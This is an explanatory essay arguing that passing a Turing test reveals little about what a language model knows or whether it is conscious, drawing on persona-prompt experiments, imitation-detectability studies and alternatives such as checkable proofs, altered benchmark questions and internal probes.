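Some researchers think we should stop treating fluent conversation as a sign of general intelligence. In *The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares fluent conversation with chess. People thought a machine would need something like human intelligence to play chess well, until machines beat the best players by searching enormous numbers of moves. Tim Bayne and Iwan Williams take a similar position on the test itself in *The Turing Test Is Not a Good Benchmark for Thought in LLMs* (2023).

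Mitchell's comparison with chess is a useful warning, but conversation is far broader than chess. A judge in a Turing test can ask the machine to discuss a contract or explain a joke, which a chess program can't do. The comparison is strongest for the short tests that models have passed, where the conversation stayed within a narrow range. It would be harder to dismiss a machine that had answered an expert's questions on dozens of unrelated subjects.

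### Being taken for intelligent

Rapaport thinks Turing was right to change the question, because whether we take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". He compares the Turing test with a television cooking contest, where the judges' preferences decide the winner and a judge who hates blue cheese may reject an excellent dish. Turing wrote in 1948 that one person might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out the rules of its behaviour, did not.

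Rapaport distinguishes between credulous and incredulous judges. Credulous judges have a friendly conversation, notice nothing odd and treat the machine as they would a person. Incredulous judges know a lot about intelligence and look for what is missing. He thinks language models have passed with credulous judges and failed with incredulous ones.

He lists 18 things that an incredulous judge might look for, including making plans, revising beliefs, remembering past conversations and caring about truth. Some of the items are out of date. He says that models can't make and carry out plans of their own, but they now work through long software projects, changing their plans when something fails. Many also have memories that last between conversations. He expected this, and describes the list as research goals that models may already have started to meet. Caring about truth is a more lasting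 problem, and a model playing a fictional student is a poor test of it.

He urges people to be more like the incredulous judges, but if intelligence is in the eye of the judge, it is hard to say that the credulous ones are making a mistake. In the cooking contest, a judge can have any taste in cheese, but a judge who says that a dish contains no nuts is either right or wrong, and someone with an allergy needs to know which. Whether a model can reason through a new problem is more like the question about nuts than the question of taste.

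Rapaport's argument about the consequences is stronger. People act on their impression of a machine before philosophers agree on whether it thinks. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, he was impressed to read in Google's AI summary that Grier was also a professor of science and technology policy. He then checked and found that the summary had merged two men with the same name. Someone who trusts a machine because it writes like an intelligent person can be misled in this way whether or not the machine thinks.

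### What a pass says about consciousness

Hardly any of these arguments are about consciousness. Block's table is meant to lack thought, and Rapaport leaves conscious experience out of his discussion. Searle says the room lacks intentionality, the property of being about something, as thoughts are, although Dennett suspected that Searle had consciousness in mind. Turing didn't deny that there was something mysterious about consciousness, but he didn't think we had to solve the mystery before deciding whether a machine could think.

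A pass would be especially poor evidence of consciousness. We rely heavily on what people tell us about their experiences, but a machine taking a Turing test has to claim human experiences whether it has any or not. If GPT-4.5's character said it was tired after class, this was not evidence that the model felt tired, because there was no class and the model was playing a part. A model rewarded in training for seeming human would learn to describe feelings in whatever way judges found most convincing. If it did have experiences of its own, they would probably be very different from a student's, and it would have to hide them to pass.

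## Why the result says little about what a model knows

A language model that knows a great deal can still fail the Turing test, and a model may pass while showing very little of what it knows. Jones and Bergen doubled GPT-4.5's win rate by changing its prompt, without teaching it anything new about the world. Judges pick the witness that best fits their idea of a person, and in a five-minute chat they decide this mostly by the witness's manner. A better way to find out what a model knows is to ask it questions without having it play a character, then check the answers.

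### The same knowledge with different results

Jones and Bergen's comparison of prompts comes close to a controlled experiment on this question. GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games without the persona and 185 of 254 with it. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, where its knowledge is stored. Prompts can also supply facts, but both of these included the same recent news and details about the study. Judges were randomly assigned to the machines, so the persona version is unlikely to have had easier judges. The difference must therefore come from how the model behaved. If anything, the more successful version showed less knowledge, because it was told to play someone who didn't know much about the world.

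A model can also know a lot and still do badly on the test. Without a persona, GPT-4o won 27 of 125 games, while ELIZA won 31 of 133. GPT-4o can explain a tax form or the causes of a war, and ELIZA can do little more than turn the judge's sentences into questions. Marcus writes that ChatGPT "gets beaten by ELIZA", which is a little strong, since the gap is under two percentage points and the margin of error is about ten. But even if the two tied, someone who saw only their scores couldn't tell which program knew more.

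The GPT-4o result doesn't fit Marcus's description of the Turing test as "a test of human gullibility" very well. Gullible judges should have taken a fluent, well-informed machine for a human, but the judges correctly rejected GPT-4o in 98 of 125 games. Its fluency and knowledge seem to have made them less likely to think it was human.

Neither comparison proves that knowledge never matters. GPT-4.5 won more often than LLaMa with the same persona, and wider knowledge may have helped, or it may just have been better at sounding like a teenager. A cleaner experiment would keep the style fixed and vary the knowledge, for example by comparing a model with a copy trained to forget chemistry and geography. Nobody seems to have tried this in a Turing test.

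The judges' questions give a rough idea of how much such knowledge could matter. Only 12% of the five-minute games included a question about knowledge or reasoning. If knowing the answer decided all of those games and none of the others, a model that could answer every question would win 12 percentage points more often than a model that could answer none. That is about a third of the effect of GPT-4.5's persona. The real effect is probably smaller, because a correct answer can also make a judge suspicious. Witnesses need everyday knowledge of things like lectures and weekends in almost every game, but all the recent language models have that.

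A model that knows less can do better on this kind of test. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a small model trained on someone's messages passed for that person far more often than OpenAI's o1, a much stronger model that had only a prompt and a memory.

### Six tasks and 72,191 judgements

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026; first circulated as *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*) is the largest study to compare imitation with performance. Judges in this *Nature Human Behaviour* study recognised GPT-3.5 Turbo every time once they could question it, but most of the study covered six simpler tasks. The researchers collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems. Another 1,916 people then judged whether single answers, half of them from humans, came from a person or a machine.

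The researchers summarised the results with a measure they call imitation detectability:

detectability = (share of human answers judged human + share of machine answers judged machine) / 2

A perfect imitator would score 50%, and one that judges always recognised would score 100%. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, programs that learn to sort answers into two groups, to do the judges' job.

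| Task | Detectability, human judges | Detectability, trained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe a picture in a sentence | 57% | 78% |
| Give one word in response to another | 53% | 94% |
| Hold a conversation | 57% | 66% |
| Name the main colour in a picture | 58% | Lower than for people |
| Name three things in a picture | 58% | 81% |
| Look around a picture (recorded or predicted eye movements) | 57% | 80% |

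People did only slightly better than guessing on every task. The classifiers detected differences that people missed on every task except colour naming. In the conversation task, the classifier processed only single sentences, while the human judges read the whole exchange.

Zhang and colleagues also report that how well a system imitated people had "minimal correlation" with standard measures of AI performance. This is only indirect evidence that passing is a poor guide to ability, because they made the comparison only for picture descriptions. The measures were BLEU and CIDEr, which score a description by how much its wording overlaps with descriptions that people wrote of the same picture. The system GIT scored higher than BLIP on both measures, but BLIP was the better imitator, and judges recognised its descriptions as machine-made only 37% of the time.

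These scores don't measure knowledge, or even accuracy, very well. If a picture shows a cat on a sofa, "a dog on a sofa" shares four of its five words with the correct description. The comparison also included at most nine systems, so a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7.

In the conversation tests, Blenderbot, an older chatbot from Meta, imitated people slightly better than ChatGPT-3.5, even though ChatGPT-3.5 could do far more. When two copies of Blenderbot talked to each other, judges called them human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for two real people. But when Blenderbot talked to a person, judges called it human only 49% of the time.

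On the other hand, GPT-4o did all six tasks without special training, and its detectability ranged from 44% to 56%. It was both one of the most capable systems in the study and a very good imitator. A system can be capable without being a good imitator, or the reverse, but the study doesn't show that this is usual.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer differs from the human one. Suppose a picture shows a mostly hidden dog, and people who see it say "wolf". A machine that also says "wolf" is wrong but imitates people well, while one that says "dog" is right but may be recognized as a machine. A machine can also be right in a way that isn't human. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 a beach photograph, and it correctly described a man resting his hand on the head of a child buried in the sand, but it missed the joke. A person who saw the same picture pointed out that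 the man's own head was out of sight, so the child's head seemed to be his.

### Judges compare witnesses with their own idea of a person

GPT-4.5 could beat real people at seeming human because, as Jones and Bergen explain, the test measures human-likeness only indirectly. It measures how well a witness fits the judge's "internal model" of a person, or how badly the witness fits the judge's idea of an AI. Real people don't always match other people's idea of a person, and some type in a stiff or odd way.

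Suppose we could score how well each witness fits a judge's idea of a person, and the judge always picked the witness with the higher score. A machine that scored higher than 73% of people would win 73% of its games. It would resemble an unusually convincing person more than a typical one. Jones and Bergen compare this with a machine that writes poetry or code better than most people. They argue that beating people doesn't count as failing the test, because some humans would also beat most other humans.

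Such a score does not measure whether what the witness types is true. A false statement lowers the score only if the judge notices it and thinks a person wouldn't have made it, and a true statement can lower the score if the judge thinks only a machine would know it.

Judges can also decide that a witness is human because it doesn't fit their idea of an AI, without crediting it with any knowledge. ELIZA won this way when judges found it too rude for a chatbot.

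Judges' expectations also change, so the same knowledge can help a witness in one decade and hurt it in another. A typed discussion of Shakespeare would have been good evidence of a human in 1950, when no machine could produce one, but in 2026 it might make a judge suspect a chatbot. Bergen says in UC San Diego's article that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", and he and Jones suggest that its results could change quickly as people's expectations do.

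It is hard to say how quickly judges improve with practice. Zhang and colleagues gave some judges practice rounds and told them after each answer whether they were right, but the judges improved only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. On the language tasks, 33 AI experts were better than other judges at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones, so experience with AI may mostly improve a judge's sense of how machines answer.

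Whether people think a witness is human can also affect how they judge what it says. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. They guessed who had written each one and rated how much they agreed with it. They guessed better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. They agreed less with justifications they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them. Length and typing errors influenced both their guesses and their agreement. So people may trust a machine more if it passes as human, even though its statements are no more likely to be true.

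### An illustrative calculation

Suppose we want to know whether a model has learned first-year chemistry, and we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it has. How much passing the test should change our minds depends on how often a model without that knowledge would also pass. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Test | Success rate if the model knows chemistry | Success rate if it doesn't | Chance that it knows chemistry, given success |
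| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-minute Turing test | 70% | 65% | 52% |
| The same test, if a model that knows more sometimes shows off | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| Ten new chemistry questions | 90% | 5% | 95% |

Because we started at 50%, the last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the first two. For the Turing test in the top row, this is 70 / (70 + 65), or 52%. We learn almost nothing from the pass, because chemistry rarely comes up and the character can answer "idk" when it does. In the second row, a pass makes it slightly less likely that the model knows chemistry.

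Even if we played a thousand games and measured the model's win rate quite precisely, we couldn't learn anything about its knowledge of chemistry unless we knew what win rate to expect with and without that knowledge. Nobody knows those expected rates to within five points, and a new prompt can change the win rate by 37 points.

Passing a Turing test can be good evidence of knowledge if the character is supposed to have that knowledge and the judges ask about it. In the gravitational-wave experiment, where Collins answered technical questions, someone who didn't follow the field would have had very little chance of passing as a physicist. If a model passed that test, it would be far stronger evidence of knowledge than if it passed as a student who says he doesn't know much.

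### What a character says and what the model knows

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, if GPT-4.5's character says it is studying psychology, the model has produced a line that suits the character. We shouldn't treat the line as the model's statement about itself, or assume that the model believes it.

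The game of twenty questions illustrates this. A person playing it thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A model may agree to think of an object without settling on one. It then gives consistent answers and at the end names something that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. Newer models that write private notes before replying could choose an object at the start, but they don't have to.

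The same goes for the life of the character a model plays in a Turing test. When a judge asks GPT-4.5 whether it has a sister, the model may make up the answer as it writes. Twenty such answers show how well the model can invent a consistent person, which is a real ability, but they show almost nothing else about the model.

Role play makes a character's ignorance much harder to interpret than its knowledge. If the character types "idk" when a judge asks what mitochondria do, the model may still know. But if it correctly answers a hard question that nobody prepared it for, the model is the most likely source of the answer. Similarly, an actor playing a doctor can recite a diagnosis from a script, but must know some medicine to answer the audience's medical questions correctly. A Turing test transcript can therefore contain good evidence of what a model knows, but playing a character like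 Jones and Bergen's introverted 19-year-old gives the model reason to reveal as little as possible.

The result is also harder to interpret when a model was trained to pass, because its developers may have rewarded the signs that judges look for. A typing error suggests a human because people type quickly and carelessly. Hasan and colleagues rewarded a model for small typing errors and other traits that made witnesses seem human. When that model makes a typing error, we can infer only that its training rewarded such errors.

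Signs of understanding could lose their value as evidence in the same way. If a student says an idea "finally clicked" after the third explanation, this is some evidence that it did. If developers reward a model whenever judges find such remarks convincing, it will learn to make them whether or not it has understood anything. Knowledge tests have a similar problem, because a model may have seen the questions and answers during training. But examiners can fix that fairly easily by writing new questions.

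### What a pass still shows

A pass does show basic competence with language. The model has to work out what a judge means by a badly typed question, keep track of who said what, and know roughly what a student does on a typical weekday. ELIZA can't do any of this reliably, and a persona prompt wouldn't help because ELIZA couldn't follow it. GPT-4.5 with the persona won far more often than ELIZA, so the test can still distinguish a program that handles conversation well from one that doesn't.

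A machine that could hold a conversation would have been astonishing in 1950. The ability is less informative now because so many models have it. Someone choosing between two models, or deciding whether to trust one with medical questions, already knows that recent models can chat.

Jones and Bergen also defend the test as a useful addition to ordinary benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks are narrow, and a model can do well on one by memorising answers or finding shortcuts. A judge in a Turing test can ask about anything and follow up a weak answer. But most judges make little use of this advantage, and a model with a persona can decline to answer. An examiner can question a model just as freely without asking it to pretend to be a person, and will usually get fuller answers.

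Some researchers give a pass more weight. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) Their evidence includes the Turing test results and achievements in areas such as mathematics and programming.

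A case like this can be strong even if no single piece of evidence settles it. Jones and Bergen likewise think that no single test of intelligence could be decisive and that a pass should be weighed alongside other kinds of evidence. But the argument for general intelligence would be nearly as strong without the Turing test results, because it rests mostly on the models' other achievements. Few people would find it convincing if passing were the only thing a model had done.

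### Better evidence of what a model knows

Researchers stopped using the Turing test as a formal benchmark long before 2026, but a policy article published in *Science* in August of that year argued that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people talk about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from CHIA, a University of Cambridge AI centre, says the article aims to move away from asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human. Several other kinds of evidence are more informative about what a model knows.

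One better test of what a model knows is a new problem whose answer can be checked. Suppose a model proves a hard theorem that nobody had proved, and writes the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model can't have memorised the proof, because nobody had one. Lean checks only whether each step follows, so slang and a charming personality don't help.

A proof like this shows that the system could solve one very hard problem, but not how many others it failed to solve or whether it could explain the main idea to a student. It also reveals little about what the system knows outside mathematics. Software can't check the answers to most questions people want to ask a model, such as whether a summary of a court case leaves out something important, so someone with the relevant knowledge still has to read those answers.

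Altered versions of familiar questions are useful when a model may have memorised the originals. In one old puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. An examiner could change it so that the farmer has only the goat. A model that has understood the question will send the farmer across once, while one that is repeating the usual solution may add unnecessary trips for the wolf.

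In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. They also added an irrelevant remark to some versions, which made every model they tested less accurate, by about 65% in the worst case. These figures don't describe current models, but the method still works.

A fall in accuracy suggests a model was relying on familiar wording. If accuracy stays the same, the model can handle that change, though it might fail with a different one. Giving people the altered questions would also help, because irrelevant details distract them too.

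A third approach is to check whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The company takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer. It calls this share the model's "hallucination rate".

In a Turing test, a model with a persona often benefits from saying "I don't know" when it does know the answer. That is a very different skill from admitting real ignorance, which Artificial Analysis's measure rewards.

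The hallucination rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest gives wrong answers to 6% of all questions. So does a model that answers only 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest. The first model knows far more, although its hallucination rate is six times as high. A low rate also doesn't show that a model can distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, because it may just have learned to decline whole categories of questions.

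Researchers can also look inside a model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained separate programs, called probes, which accurately worked out the state of the board from the model's internal activity. A probe might find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the activity to match a board on which one piece had changed colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on that board. This is good evidence that the model kept track of the game and wasn't just repeating common sequences of moves.

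Othello has 64 squares and simple rules, so the researchers knew exactly what to look for. It is much harder to say what activity inside a model would show that it understands a lease or a joke. Finding a fact there also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it when it matters.

A probe could still help when a model is playing a character who claims to know nothing. Researchers could train the probe to recognise correct answers in the model's internal activity, then check whether the right answer is there while the character types "idk". For most purposes, it would be easier to remove the persona and ask the question again.
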